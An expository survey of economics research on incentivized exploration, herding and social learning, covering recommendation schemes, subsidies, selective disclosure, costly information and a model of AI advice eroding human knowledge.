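Most restaurants and medicines don't give everyone the same result, so one try is weak evidence of quality. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis, 2015) gives a simple method for this case. It divides people into groups of L. Everyone in the first group takes option 1, which looks better at the outset. In each later group, the platform picks one person at random and recommends option 2 to them. It recommends to the others whichever option looks better given the first group's results. A person recommended option 2 doesn't know whether she was picked at random or whether option 1 did badly. If the groups are large enough, she probably wasn't picked at random, so she follows the advice.

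For this to work, L must be at least

1 + (μ₁ − μ₂) / E[Y⁺].

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are what people expect the two options to be worth at the start. Y is how much better option 2 looks than option 1 after the first group's results, and Y⁺ is Y when that is positive and 0 otherwise. (Formally, the guarantee also requires a minimum number of first results.)

In the example with fixed payments, Y⁺ averages 1/12, because option 2 looks better only if option 1 paid less than 0. The platform therefore needs groups of 25, and one of persons 26 to 50 tries option 2. The cutoff policy finishes exploring sooner, by person 6, but the method of Mansour and colleagues doesn't require fixed payments.

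The required group size depends heavily on what people believe at the start. If option 1 paid between −0.1 and 5 instead of between −1 and 5, the platform would need groups of 2,500. If it paid between 0 and 5, no group would be large enough.

Once the platform has enough results for every option, it can run any bandit algorithm it likes. In each group, one randomly chosen person gets the algorithm's choice and the others get the option that looks best. The algorithm learns as it would on its own, but more slowly by a constant factor. Mansour and colleagues also designed an algorithm of their own whose regret over T people is at most

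c_P + c₀ × min((m/Δ) log T, √(mT log T)),

where m is the number of options, Δ is the gap between the best option and the second best, and c₀ is a fixed constant. The second term is about what the best bandit algorithms achieve when they can give orders. The need to persuade people adds only c_P, which depends on their initial beliefs and not on the length of the line. But c_P can be arbitrarily large even with two options, and in some examples it grows exponentially with the number of options.

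If no run of results from option 1 could make option 2 look better, people will never try option 2. This can happen even when everyone is very unsure about both. Suppose two dishes come from the same kitchen, the second is expected to be 1 point worse than the first, and learning the quality of the first doesn't change that expected difference. Then even if the first dish turns out to be terrible, people will expect the second to be worse.

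### What people have to accept

Under these schemes, people must either use Bayes' rule to reason about a policy they can't observe or trust someone who has checked it. They may also dislike advice without reasons, or the thought that the platform has chosen them to explore.

Mansour and colleagues argue that the scheme is fair because nobody does worse, on average, than they would by ignoring the platform and picking the option that looked best at the start. That is true, but persons 2 to 6 in the table would still do better if the platform told them what it knew.

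The guarantee also weakens when people affect one another. *Bayesian Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and colleagues, 2016) studies a platform that may have its own aims and advises several people at once, such as drivers who can crowd each other's roads. Advice that people are willing to follow can't leave them worse off on average than their own first choice if they arrive one at a time, but it can if they arrive in groups. The platform may even be able to bring a group's total payoff well below that of the worst equilibrium they would reach without it.

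The platform also needs to know everything its users know. If person 2 hears from a friend that option 1 paid 0.5, she will refuse to try option 2. *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (2026) shows that when users have outside information, the platform can no longer guarantee that they follow its advice. The paper therefore assumes only that people avoid options that are clearly worse than another option. Private signals like these also limit what a planner can achieve in the herding models.

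Medical trials already work similarly. Doctors assign or recommend treatments without telling patients how others in the trial are doing, partly to keep the results valid. Mansour and colleagues hope that well-designed recommendations could make more patients willing to take part, but they call their current approach "highly idealized".

### The price of needing consent

*The Price of Incentivizing Exploration* (Sellke and Slivkins, 2020) works out how much a platform loses by having to persuade people, in the case where people consider the options unrelated. It studies *Thompson sampling*, a standard bandit algorithm from 1933 that picks each option with the probability that it is the best one given the results so far. The paper proves that people will follow the algorithm's recommendations once it has enough results for every option. If all the options look equally good at the start, it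 needs no initial results.

The need to persuade people therefore adds losses only while the platform collects those first results. These losses typically grow polynomially with the number of options, but exponentially with the strength of people's beliefs. With two options, if people are as sure about each as if they had already seen M results for it, the number of people who must come before both have been tried grows at least exponentially with M. The platform can persuade someone to try the alternative only if new results for the favourite might be bad enough to make the alternative look better, and the chance of that shrinks quickly as beliefs get stronger. The losses are much smaller when one option is well known and the many others are new, but two well-known options are enough to make them grow exponentially again.

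Sellke and Slivkins also found that each result gives the platform more information, which lets it explore more often with later people, as the rising cutoffs in the first example show. They proved that a platform can ever get people to try an option if and only if, for each alternative, there is some chance that the alternative's true average is lower than what people initially expect from the option.

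### Paying people to explore

A platform can also pay people to explore. In the two-restaurant example, a payment of 1 point is enough to send the first diner to the Lantern, and later diners gain far more than that from her visit.

*Incentivizing exploration* (Frazier, Kempe and colleagues, 2014) studies a planner who offers payments to people who would otherwise always choose the option that looks best. It examines the trade-off between the total paid and the total reward. One of its examples is an agency that funds scientists to do risky research.

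A platform can also combine payments with secrecy. Kremer and colleagues showed that a platform with a limited budget should spend all of it on person 2, because more people benefit when somebody explores sooner. In their example, a bonus of 0.5 for trying option 2 raises her cutoff from 1 to 2. With a bonus of 2, she would try it whatever option 1 had paid.

Sellke and Slivkins suggest paying only for the first few trials of each option, then letting Thompson sampling choose what to recommend. In one natural case, the number of paid trials needed per option grows only with the logarithm of the number of options. If the options are restaurants, for example, new ones could cover the cost with a modest entry fee.

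Mansour and colleagues point out that paying people to explore changes who does it. Paid medical trials may attract poorer patients, and discounts attract customers who care more about price, so the results may not apply to everyone else. A discount also doesn't really make up for a bad reaction to a drug. Che and Hörner add that it is hard to check whether a paid reviewer tried the product conscientiously and gave an honest opinion.

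### Showing people real reviews, but not all of them

*Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2018) describes a platform meant to work without most of the trust and Bayesian reasoning that recommendations require. It shows each person the actual choices and ratings of some earlier people instead of giving advice. The platform must decide who will see whose reviews before any results come in, so it can't pick out flattering ones, and anyone who sees a person's review must also see everything that person saw. People can then take the reviews at face value, without wondering why earlier people chose as they did or what the platform is hiding.

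The simplest design starts with many small "focus groups" whose members see only one another's reviews. Suppose the Harbour pleases 50 per cent of diners and the Lantern 70 per cent. Diners expect a restaurant with no reviews to please 50 per cent, judge any other by its average review, and choose the Harbour in a tie. In a group of two, the first diner goes to the Harbour, and the second goes to the Lantern if the first had a bad meal. A hundred such pairs produce about fifty Lantern reviews. Later diners who see all 200 reviews will find that the Lantern has the higher average more than 99 per cent of the time. If everyone instead chose in a single line and saw all earlier reviews, one bad first meal at the Lantern could lead every later diner to avoid it.

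Bad luck makes people explore here, and the separate groups keep one group's bad luck from spreading to everyone. However, the number of focus groups is fixed in advance, so they waste meals when one restaurant is obviously better and learn too little when the two are close in quality. Regret grows like T^(2/3), which is about 10,000 for a million people, ignoring constants and logarithms.

A middle level of people reduces regret to T^(4/7), or about 2,700. Each of them sees the reviews from one batch of focus groups. If one restaurant is much better, every batch shows it and everyone in the middle level goes there. If the two are close, some batches favour one and some the other by chance, so the middle level keeps trying both. With more levels, linked in a more complicated way, regret falls to about the square root of T, or 1,000, which is the best any bandit algorithm can do in the worst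 case. In the simpler designs most people can see nearly all the reviews, and even in the last one everyone sees a substantial share of them.

This approach still works only if people find an option their group hasn't tried at least moderately attractive, and if their estimates stay close to the average reviews once they have enough of them. Immorlica and colleagues allow people to be somewhat optimistic or pessimistic, to differ from one another and to start with strong opinions. But in the researchers' simulations, exploration became much less efficient as those initial opinions got stronger.

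Leaks can also lead the whole population to the worse restaurant, for example if a few early diners are celebrities whose experiences everyone hears about. The design still works if families and friends share their experiences, as long as these circles are small and separate. Friends might also notice that they see different ratings for the same restaurant. Immorlica and colleagues suggest putting people who know each other in the same group, and note that the differences shrink as reviews accumulate.

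### Reviewers who keep quiet

All of these schemes assume that the platform learns how every choice turned out, or at least gets honest reports from a steady share of people. Bénabou and Vellodi (2025), in *(Pro-)Social Learning and Strategic Disclosure*, asked what happens when people decide whether to leave a review. In their model, three people choose in turn whether to try something new. Each chooses selfishly but then wants to help those who come later. They can leave a truthful review or say nothing.

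Suppose a new café is worth a visit if it is more than 50 per cent likely to be good, and everyone starts at 60 per cent. The first visitor has a mediocre meal that lowers her estimate to 48 per cent. If she says so, nobody else will go. If she keeps quiet, the second person will probably try it, at a small expected loss, and may discover something useful for the third. She may therefore stay silent. If the meal had been bad enough to lower her estimate to 10 per cent, she would warn everyone, and if it had been good, she would say so.

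Reviews are then mostly very good or very bad, and the absence of a review is mildly bad news. This fits studies that Bénabou and Vellodi cite, in which extreme reviews are common and unreported experiences are worse on average. Other explanations are possible, such as fear of retaliation by the seller.

Making reviews easier to leave is not enough to solve this. When few people can easily review, making it easier leads people to hide a wider range of disappointing experiences, because the next person is more likely to report what they find. When nearly everyone can easily review, others become suspicious of silence, so people can't use it to encourage others to explore, and fewer do. The model has only three people, and Bénabou and Vellodi expect a longer sequence to be considerably more complicated, because people would also consider how their silence affects later reviews.

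### Evidence from real platforms

There is little evidence that platforms use recommendations in this way, and less that people respond as the models predict. The clearest case is the navigation app Waze. Kremer and colleagues cite a talk in which its president said that Waze often sends drivers down a route because it has no information about that route. They add that Waze has to limit how often it does this, or drivers will stop using the app. Che and Hörner mention that Google periodically reshuffles its search results to give new or little-known sites some exposure.

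They also note that online ratings look inflated. A 2008 study found that 60 per cent of reviews on Amazon gave the top score. Their theory implies that a platform acting in its users' interests might tolerate some inflation. But sellers have an obvious reason to inflate their own ratings, and another study classed up to 16 per cent of Yelp reviews as suspected fakes.

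## From 2018: how fast groups learn and what a planner can do about it

With unbounded signals, a line of people is certain to settle on the right choice, but this can take so long that the expected number of wrong choices is infinite. From 2018, theorists worked out when that happens and whether a planner can prevent it.

### Why success slows learning down

Xavier Vives had already found the basic problem in *How Fast Do Rational Agents Learn?* (1993). In his model, a large crowd acts in every period, and everyone then sees a noisy summary of its actions, such as a market price. According to Tian's *Essays in Informational Economics* (2016), the more accurate the past evidence is, the less people's current actions reveal about their own information.

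A simplified version shows how strong the effect is. Suppose that people want to estimate an unknown number. In each round, a new crowd arrives, and each member has a private signal whose error has a variance of 1. They also share a public estimate with precision τ, where precision means one divided by the variance of the error. The best personal estimate gives the private signal a weight of 1/(1 + τ) and the public estimate the rest. Everyone then sees the crowd's average estimate, blurred by a random error with a variance of 1. Each round therefore adds

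(1/(1 + τ))²

to the public precision. The first round adds 1, but once the precision has reached 10, a round adds less than 0.01. It takes about 440 rounds to reach a precision of 10 and about 3,100 to reach 20. If people announced their signals instead of their best estimates, 10 and 20 rounds would be enough.

### What a million choices are worth

In Vives's model people can choose any number. Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz (2017), in *The Speed of Sequential Asymptotic Learning*, returned to the line with two options and unbounded signals. They measured learning by the logarithm of the public odds in favour of the truth. If everyone could see all earlier signals, this logarithm would grow in proportion to the number of people, and the chance of a mistake would shrink exponentially. They proved that it always grows more slowly when people see only choices. The growth is only slightly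 slower for some signals, but far slower for normally distributed ones.

Suppose each diner's signal has a standard deviation of 2 and an average of +1 if the Harbour is better and −1 if the Lantern is. A signal then favours the better restaurant 69 per cent of the time, and each one adds 0.5 to the log odds on average. If every diner goes to the Harbour, the evidence grows as follows.

| Diners so far, all at the Harbour | Public odds that the Harbour is better | Signals that would be worth as much, on average |
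|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 to 1 | 8 |
| 1 million | 260 to 1 | 11 |
| 1 billion | 890 to 1 | 14 |

After many diners in a row have chosen the Harbour, only an extremely strong signal could send the next diner to the Lantern, and such signals are very rare when the distribution is normal. Later diners therefore learn almost nothing when she chooses the Harbour. Over time, the log odds grow only like the square root of the logarithm of the number of diners.

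With normal signals, the expected time until the line stops making mistakes is also infinite, because the chance that the first mistake comes from the nth diner shrinks hardly faster than 1/n. Peter Sørensen had conjectured in his 1996 thesis that this was true of all signals. Hann-Caruthers and colleagues disproved this with signals whose log odds have *thick tails*, meaning that very strong signals are rare but not extremely rare. They also found that, whatever the signals, the chance of more than n switches between the restaurants falls exponentially with n. Slow learning therefore comes from long runs of wrong choices rather than from many separate runs.

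### A test for finite mistakes

Rosenberg and Vieille (2019), in *On the Efficiency of Social Learning*, found exactly which signals make learning efficient, so that the expected number of mistakes is finite. Let F(x) be the probability that a person's private belief is below x, averaged over the two states. Learning is efficient if and only if

∫₀¹ dx / F(x) is finite.

A rough argument shows where the integral comes from. Suppose that the Lantern is better but every diner so far has gone to the Harbour, and let x be the public probability that the Lantern is better. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a mistaken run lasts until the public probability has fallen to x is roughly proportional to x. The next diner breaks the run only if her private belief in the Harbour is below x, which happens with probability of about 2F(x) when the Lantern is better and much less when it isn't. If she doesn't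 break it, x falls by about 2xF(x), so it takes about dx/(2xF(x)) diners for x to fall by a small amount dx. Each of these diners is there by mistake with a probability proportional to x, so the x cancels and the expected number of mistakes made while x falls by dx is proportional to dx/F(x). Adding these up gives the integral.

In Smith and Sørensen's unbounded example, private beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 when averaged over the two states, so F(x) = x and the integral of 1/x down to zero is infinite. The chance that the first n diners are all wrong is about 1/(πn), and the sum of these chances over n grows without limit. The opening run of wrong choices alone averages about 4.5 mistakes among the first million diners, and another 0.7 each time the line becomes ten times longer.

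Whether learning is efficient depends on how often people receive very strong signals. Suppose F(x) shrinks like x^α as x approaches zero. Learning is efficient if α is less than 1 and inefficient otherwise. In one common family of distributions, the chance of a private belief below 1 per cent is 6.4 per cent when α = ½, 1 per cent when α = 1 and 0.03 per cent when α = 2. Efficient learning therefore requires people to be nearly certain quite often. When α = 2, the expected length of the opening mistake, counting only the first n diners, grows like the square root of n.

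Normal signals also fail the test when only their average depends on the state, but they can pass it if their variance does. Suppose a signal has the same average in both states but a larger variance when the Lantern is better. Extreme signals are then strong evidence for the Lantern, and the expected length of a wrong herd at the Harbour is finite if the variance is more than twice as large when the Lantern is better. No signal is comparably strong evidence for the Harbour, so a wrong herd at the Lantern may last for ever.

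### Seeing less of the past

Rosenberg and Vieille proved that, under mild conditions, whether the expected number of mistakes is finite doesn't depend on whether people see the whole history or only the previous choice. With evenly spread beliefs, it is infinite in both cases, but the pattern of mistakes differs. People who see the whole history may start with a very long run of wrong choices. Those who see only the previous choice keep switching, so the expected wait for the first right choice is finite, but shorter runs of mistakes keep recurring.

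Rosenberg and Vieille also considered people who see one randomly chosen earlier choice. Such people learn much more slowly, as the proofs in the *Supplement to "On the Efficiency of Social Learning"* show. Each new diner is a little more accurate than the average of those before her, but adding one person to a large crowd hardly changes the average that the next diner samples. With evenly spread beliefs, the millionth diner is wrong about 5 per cent of the time, against about one time in a million when diners see the previous choice. The expected number of mistakes is infinite for practically any signals, including those that pass the test when people see everything.

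### Slightly underrating other people

People who decide in sequence learn slowly because they follow the crowd too readily for their choices to reveal much about their own signals. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2023), in *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning*, found that a mistaken belief can fix this. In their model, people interpret their own signals correctly but think that other people's very strong signals are rarer than they are. An exponent describes how rare these signals are, and a larger exponent means they are rarer. If the true exponent is α and everyone believes that other people's is a larger number, a, then learning is efficient when a is between α and α + 1, for any α.

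After n diners in a row have chosen the same restaurant, people think the chance that the other one is better is roughly n^(−1/a). The next diner chooses the other one only if her signal outweighs that belief. The probability of this is about n^(−α/a) if the crowd is wrong and about n^(−(α+1)/a) if it is right. The table gives the results for evenly spread beliefs, where α = 1.

| What people believe the exponent is | Chance that diner n breaks a wrong herd | Chance that diner n breaks a right herd | Result |
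|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/n² | 1/n⁴ | A wrong herd may last for ever |
| 1 (correct) | 1/n | 1/n² | Right in the end, but expected mistakes are infinite |
| 1.5 | 1/n^0.67 | 1/n^1.33 | Expected mistakes are finite |
| 2.5 | 1/n^0.4 | 1/n^0.8 | No herd ever lasts |

The chances leave out constant factors. A wrong herd is certain to break if the chances in the second column add up to infinity, and a right one can last if those in the third column have a finite sum. The correct belief barely meets the first condition, so wrong herds break too slowly. People who slightly overrate others do even worse, because their wrong herds may never break.

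Each person in such a group would do better, given what everyone else does, if she judged the others correctly. Her misjudgment helps later people, who can learn more from her choice, as with Bernardo and Welch's overconfident diners. The theorem also requires everyone to have the same mistaken belief and to know that they all have it. It concerns only whether the expected number of mistakes is finite, and Arieli and colleagues could not calculate that number.

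Random noise can also speed up learning. In *Privacy-Aware Sequential Learning* (2025), people hide their private signals by sometimes reporting the opposite of their choice, with a probability that depends on the signal. With normal signals, the public log odds then grow like the logarithm of the number of people instead of like the square root of that logarithm.

### A planner whom people obey

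A planner who could tell everyone how to respond to their signals wouldn't need such mistakes. Smith and colleagues studied a planner who sees choices but not signals, gives later people less weight, and sets a rule for each person, such as "go to the Lantern only if your private belief in the Harbour is below 20 per cent".

When signals are bounded, this planner still allows herds, and some of them are wrong. In the bounded example, selfish diners all go to the Harbour once the public belief in it reaches two thirds. The planner keeps them responding to their signals past that point, until the extra mistakes do more harm than the information does good for later people. The more weight the planner gives to later people, the closer to certainty the public belief must be before the herd starts, and the chance of a wrong herd shrinks to zero as the planner becomes perfectly patient. In a thesis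 that contains an earlier version of the article, Tian concludes that herding comes from the difficulty of expressing a private signal through a few possible actions, rather than from selfishness.

The planner's rule is *contrarian*, because it makes people lean against the choice that the public belief favours. A selfish diner goes to the Harbour if she thinks it more than 50 per cent likely to be the better restaurant, and that threshold stays the same whatever the crowd has done. The planner raises the threshold as the crowd grows more confident in the Harbour. This result holds under the same condition that rules out cascades among selfish diners, and normal signals meet that condition.

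Tian works out a case in which a professor chooses first and cares only about how well a student, who sees the choice, will do. Private beliefs are evenly spread. If both start out 80 per cent sure that the Harbour is better, the professor should go there only if he is still at least 67 per cent sure after seeing his signal. If they start out 90 per cent sure, his threshold should be 75 per cent. In odds, the threshold is the square root of the starting odds, so 4 to 1 gives 2 to 1 and 9 to 1 gives 3 to 1. With these thresholds, the professor goes to the Lantern more often, and his going to the Harbour is more convincing to the student.

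When the starting belief is 80 per cent, the student's chance of choosing well rises only slightly, from 86.8 to 87.2 per cent, while the professor's own chance falls from 84 to 82.2 per cent. A planner who gave both equal weight would lean against the crowd less strongly, but in a long line each choice informs many more people.

The planner may even want people to use an option that nobody would otherwise choose. Suppose the Harbour has two identical tables and one costs a penny more. Selfish diners would never choose the more expensive one. But if only diners with strong signals for the Harbour chose it, later diners could tell confident choices from hesitant ones, and that information could be worth far more than a penny.

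If people are selfish, the planner can get the same behaviour with payments that depend on each person's choice and the next person's. The next choice depends on a new signal, so it gives some evidence of whether the first was right. With two options, the payments reward people whose successors copy them. Tian compares this with the way universities reward academics for citations.

Better rules don't always make a group learn faster in the long run. Vives returned to his own model in 1997 and found that a group acting for the common good would reveal more of its private information, but in the long run its precision would grow at the same slow rate as a selfish group's.

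### A planner who has to persuade

Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026), in *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning*, asked whether a planner can make learning efficient when people are free to choose. The planner sees all earlier choices and decides what each person learns about them, which could be nothing, the last few choices or a random hint. The planner can also offer each person a subsidy for one of the two options, paid only if the person takes that option. The subsidy may depend on what the planner has told that person. People know how the scheme works, and a right choice is worth 1 to them.

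Their results cover signals for which F(x) shrinks like x^α. If α is below 1, learning is efficient without any help. If α is 1 or more, a planner could still make it efficient if people obeyed, for example by ordering them to behave like Arieli and colleagues' condescending people. So two options are enough to convey the necessary information. But when people choose for themselves, learning can be efficient only if the planner offers infinitely many people subsidies that come arbitrarily close to 1, the full value of a right choice.

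It follows that no planner can make learning efficient with a finite budget that has to cover every offer, and that no way of selecting information can do so alone. The second result answers a question that Rosenberg and Vieille had left open.

The proof compares how much a choice teaches the planner with how likely the choice is to be wrong. First, a private signal can reduce a person's chance of a mistake only by a limited factor, because if she would have been wrong without it, the signal may support her error. This happens a quarter of the time when beliefs are evenly spread. Second, if subsidies stay well below 1, one choice changes the planner's log odds, on average, by at most a fixed multiple of that person's chance of a mistake before she sees her signal.

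To illustrate the second step, suppose private beliefs are evenly spread and the public belief in the Harbour is 99 per cent. A diner who goes to the Harbour, as nearly all do, raises the log odds by 0.02. One who goes to the Lantern lowers them by about 5.3, but only three diners in 10,000 do so. The average size of the change, in either direction, is about 0.022, roughly twice the 1 per cent chance that the crowd is wrong.

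To approach certainty, the planner needs the log odds to grow without limit. Each increase in the log odds requires a proportional number of mistakes on average, so the expected number of mistakes must also grow without limit. In this example, while a herd lasts, cutting the chance of a mistake from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent takes a little more than one mistake on average, and so does every further tenfold cut. When α is below 1, strong signals are common enough that each further cut takes fewer mistakes than the last, and the expected total stays finite.

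Hiding information doesn't avoid this, because it makes people's choices more informative but also more often wrong.

Selective disclosure can still help. Suppose nearly all signals are right two times in three, and a rare few reveal the truth. If everyone sees all earlier choices, people copy the first person until someone learns the truth, and this first herd is wrong about 33 per cent of the time. If the planner hides the first choice from the second person, the third person can combine two independent choices with her own signal, and the chance of a wrong herd falls to about 26 per cent. Nobody yet knows which disclosure policy leads to the fewest mistakes in general.

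### Large offers that few people accept

Brandl and colleagues proved that a planner can make learning efficient while keeping its expected total payment as small as it likes, if there is no limit on the subsidies it can offer. This holds even when everyone sees the whole history.

Suppose again that private beliefs are evenly spread and that the public belief in the Harbour is 99.9 per cent. Without a subsidy, a diner goes to the Lantern only if her private belief in the Harbour is below 0.1 per cent, but the planner wants her to go if it is below 1 per cent. A diner whose private belief is 1 per cent ends up 91 per cent sure of the Harbour, so the planner has to offer her 0.82 to make the Lantern equally attractive. Each diner who turns the offer down reveals that her private belief was not below 1 per cent, which raises the log odds ten times as much as choosing the Harbour would without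 the subsidy. Only about one diner in 8,300 accepts.

The full scheme uses this method with a threshold that falls slowly. With these signals, the planner could ensure that diner n goes against the crowd whenever her signal against it is stronger than 0.1/n^(2/3). If everyone goes to the Harbour from the start, the planner makes its first offer after about 125 diners. It offers the 1,000th diner about 0.67 and the 10,000th about 0.998, and the offers to the first million diners add up to nearly a million. But the chance that diner n accepts shrinks like 1/n^(4/3), and these chances have a finite sum. The expected payments to the whole endless line come to less than 0.11, about a ninth of the value of one right choice. Lowering the 0.1 in the threshold to 0.01 makes the expected payments a hundred times smaller.

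The threshold has to fall more slowly than 1/n, its rate without subsidies, or people would learn too slowly. But it should fall no more slowly than 1/√n, or too many people with misleading signals would leave a correct herd. These are the same limits as for condescending people, because the subsidies make people act as if they trusted the crowd slightly less.

The scheme relies heavily on diners having the same tastes. The 10,000th diner, if she has an ordinary signal, expects almost exactly 1 at the Harbour and 0.998 at the Lantern. Anyone with even a slight preference for the Lantern would take the money, and the planner would have to pay nearly 1 each time.

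The impossibility result doesn't cover normal signals, whose tails are thinner, although Brandl and colleagues expect it to hold for them too. It also assumes that subsidies can't depend on what the next person does, whereas those of Smith and colleagues do. The standard is demanding, since a mistake by the billionth person counts as much as one by the first. Brandl and colleagues conjecture that a planner with a fixed budget couldn't do much better than full disclosure even if later mistakes counted for slightly less.

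### Groups that keep receiving signals

In these lines, each person gets one signal and chooses once. Suppose instead that each analyst in a fixed group gets a new private report every month and then publishes a recommendation to buy or sell. The analysts see one another's recommendations but not the reports. Eventually they will all be right, because each could learn the truth from her own reports. The probability of a mistake falls exponentially over time, so the expected number of mistakes is finite. The question is how much faster a large group learns than one person.

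A hundred analysts who shared their reports would learn a hundred times as fast as one, but if they share only recommendations, their learning speed has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the size of the group. *Rational Groupthink* (Harel, Mossel, Strack and Tamuz, 2021) proves this for people who all see one another's choices and care only about the current choice. With normally distributed signals, a group of any size learns more slowly than four people who see each other's signals. *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks* (Huang, Strack and Tamuz, 2024) extends the limit to people who plan ahead and see only some of the others' choices, provided that information can eventually travel from anyone to anyone else.

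Florian Brandl proved in *The Social Learning Barrier* (2025) that when people choose repeatedly, the ceiling on learning speed holds for the slowest learner in the group even if a planner dictates what everyone does. When people instead choose once each, one after another, obeying the planner is enough to make learning efficient. Brandl also gives a simple rule that lets a group learn fast, in which people follow their own signals if these are strong enough and otherwise do what most people did in the previous period.

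The rule shows why adding analysts stops helping. Suppose that each report is right 70 per cent of the time. An analyst's own reports then add an average of 0.34 a month to her log odds in favour of the truth. Analysts must be able to correct a wrong group recommendation from their own reports, so the threshold for "decisive enough" can't be higher than about 0.34 times the number of months. But misleading reports will sometimes reach that threshold. Reports with total log odds of T are e^T times as likely in the state they favour as in the other, so after n months the chance of being misled in this way is about e^(−0.34n). It falls by about 29 per cent a month, against 8 per cent for an analyst working alone. Four analysts pooling their reports would do roughly as well. Adding more analysts makes the majority more reliable, but it doesn't make any one analyst's own reports less likely to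 mislead her.

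## From 2021: learning when information is costly to gather

In the models covered so far, people get their signals free or learn as a by-product of choosing. In practice, they often have to spend time or money first, as an investor does when reading a company's accounts. People who can see others' choices may prefer to skip that work, but those choices are only as informative as the research behind them. Economists had studied this conflict for two decades before 2021. Since then, they have also asked how a platform should respond to it and what happens when artificial intelligence does the research instead.

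### What a signal is worth

Suppose the diners in Smith and Sørensen's unbounded example still see all earlier choices, but each must now pay for her signal. A right choice is worth 1. A diner who copies the crowd is wrong with probability e, and one who also uses a signal is wrong with probability e − e², so the signal is worth e² to her. That is 0.25 for the first diner, 0.01 once the crowd's choice is 90 per cent likely to be right, and 0.0001 once it is 99 per cent likely to be right.

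Suppose a signal costs 0.02. Three visits in a row to the same restaurant reduce e to 12.5 per cent, at which point a signal is worth only 0.016. The next diner therefore copies without buying one, as does everyone after her. The line settles on the wrong restaurant about 13 per cent of the time, whereas with free signals it would be certain to settle on the right one eventually. To reduce that error rate to 1 per cent, a signal would have to cost no more than a ten-thousandth of the value of a right choice.

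### Somebody has to find it cheap

Burguet and Vives (2000), in *Social learning and costly information acquisition*, studied people who estimate a number, choose how precise a signal to buy, and see a noisy average of earlier estimates. If the public estimate has precision τ, its expected squared error is 1/τ, and a little extra precision reduces that error at the rate 1/τ². If precision costs 0.01 a unit, nobody buys any once τ reaches 10. If the marginal cost of precision instead starts at zero and rises, people always buy a little. Burguet and Vives proved that public precision stops growing if and only if the first bit has a positive marginal cost. In that case, a planner who cared almost equally about everyone would raise public precision far beyond the point where selfish people stop, and ever further as the planner became more patient.

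Everyone in their model faces the same costs. Ali (2018), in *Herding with costly information*, let costs differ. When people choose among a few options, they are certain to learn the right one if and only if, for any cost however small, some of them can get a signal strong enough to overturn the crowd's view for less. When the best choice shifts with every change in belief, even a weak signal is enough, as long as some people can get it for almost nothing. Ali showed that this second result applies to traders facing a flexible share price, although they can only buy, sell or stay out.

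The condition does not determine how fast the line learns. If diners' costs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, the line eventually learns, but when the crowd is 99 per cent sure, only one diner in 2,000 buys a signal.

Free information doesn't always replace bought information. Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues (2023), in *Free Information Acquisition*, used a model and an experiment to question the common assumption that it does. Suppose a diner is choosing between two restaurants, and a guidebook makes her 80 per cent sure that the Harbour is better than the Lantern. A tip that is right 70 per cent of the time can't change her choice, so she won't pay for one. If she first gets a free tip for the Lantern, she is only 63 per cent sure of the Harbour. A second tip would then raise her chance of choosing the better restaurant by about 7 percentage points, so it may be worth buying.

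Charging people to look at others' choices can also help, because those with strong private signals won't pay to look, so their choices stay informative. In *Social learning through endogenous information acquisition*, subjects could pay to see earlier decisions. The results supported the prediction that a small charge improves decisions, although subjects who paid to look often did worse as a result, partly because they tended to conform.

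### Hiding the record for a while

Glazer, Kremer and Perry (2015), in *Crowd Learning without Herding*, studied what a platform should show people whose own research is costly. The paper was published in 2021 as *The Wisdom of the Crowd When Acquiring Information Is Costly*, with crowdfunding as its main case. The platform sees whether each investor backs a project, but not what research she did or how the project turned out. Platforms that recommend untried options, by contrast, learn how those options turn out.

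Suppose a project is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and a right decision is worth 1. Research costs 0.1. It reveals a flaw in an unsound project half the time, and never in a sound one. An investor who thinks the project is sound with probability μ gains 0.5 × (1 − μ) − 0.1 from research, so she does the research only if μ is at most 80 per cent.

If everyone sees every decision, the first three investors do research, though the third is only just willing. If none of them finds a flaw, the fourth is 89 per cent sure that the project is sound and backs it without doing any research. A planner who gives each investor 0.9 times as much weight as the one before would want six to do research. The planner can't achieve this by telling people to do research as long as nobody has found a flaw, because the fourth investor would infer from the instruction that the first three found nothing.

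The best policy is to publish the first two decisions, keep the next three secret, and publish everything when the sixth investor arrives. The third, fourth and fifth investors know only that two people found no flaw, so they are 80 per cent sure and still do research.

| Policy | Investors who do research if nobody finds a flaw | Chance that an unsound project is never caught |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every decision | 3 | 12.5% |
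| Publish the first two, then hide three | 5 | 3.1% |
| Order people to do research | 6 | 1.6% |

Under secrecy, if the third investor finds a flaw, the fourth and fifth still pay for research, and each has an even chance of missing the flaw and backing a project the platform knows is bad. This is why the platform ends the secrecy after the fifth investor. Glazer and colleagues proved that sending each investor a private message would do no better.

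The platform would not need secrecy if both states were equally likely and research were equally accurate in both. An instruction to do research would then reveal nothing about which way the earlier evidence pointed, and people would follow it. Like the recommendation schemes, this scheme assumes that the platform can commit to a policy.

### Advice that replaces effort

Most decisions also depend on facts specific to the person deciding. Bobkova and Mass (2023) added such unknowns to Burguet and Vives's model, and they are central to *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026). A doctor, for example, needs to understand both the disease in general and the patient in front of her. Working on the case teaches her about the patient and also adds a little to what all doctors know. She gains nothing noticeable from that addition, so she ignores it. An AI system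 that gives good advice about the patient removes her main reason for doing the work.

In the model, each generation of people faces a task that has a general and a personal part. With one illustrative set of numbers, a person's payoff is

G(X) × G(1 + 4e + τ) − e^1.2/1.2.

Here e is effort, X is the precision of the community's general knowledge, and τ is the precision of the AI's advice about the person's own case. G(x) is the chance that an estimate of precision x falls within 1 of the truth. The two chances multiply because advice about a particular case is useless to someone who lacks the general knowledge to apply it. The next generation's general knowledge is

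new X = 1 / (0.25 + 1/(X + 100e)),

where 100e is what the community's pooled effort adds and 0.25 reflects how fast old knowledge goes out of date. The table shows where this process ends if the community starts with plenty of general knowledge.

| Chance of getting one's own case right with no effort | Effort, compared with no AI | Chance of getting the general part right | Long-run payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
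| 68% (no AI) | 100% | 92% | 0.65 |
| 76% | 42% | 88% | 0.68 |
| 80% | 15% | 82% | 0.66 |
| 82% | 5% | 72% | 0.59 |
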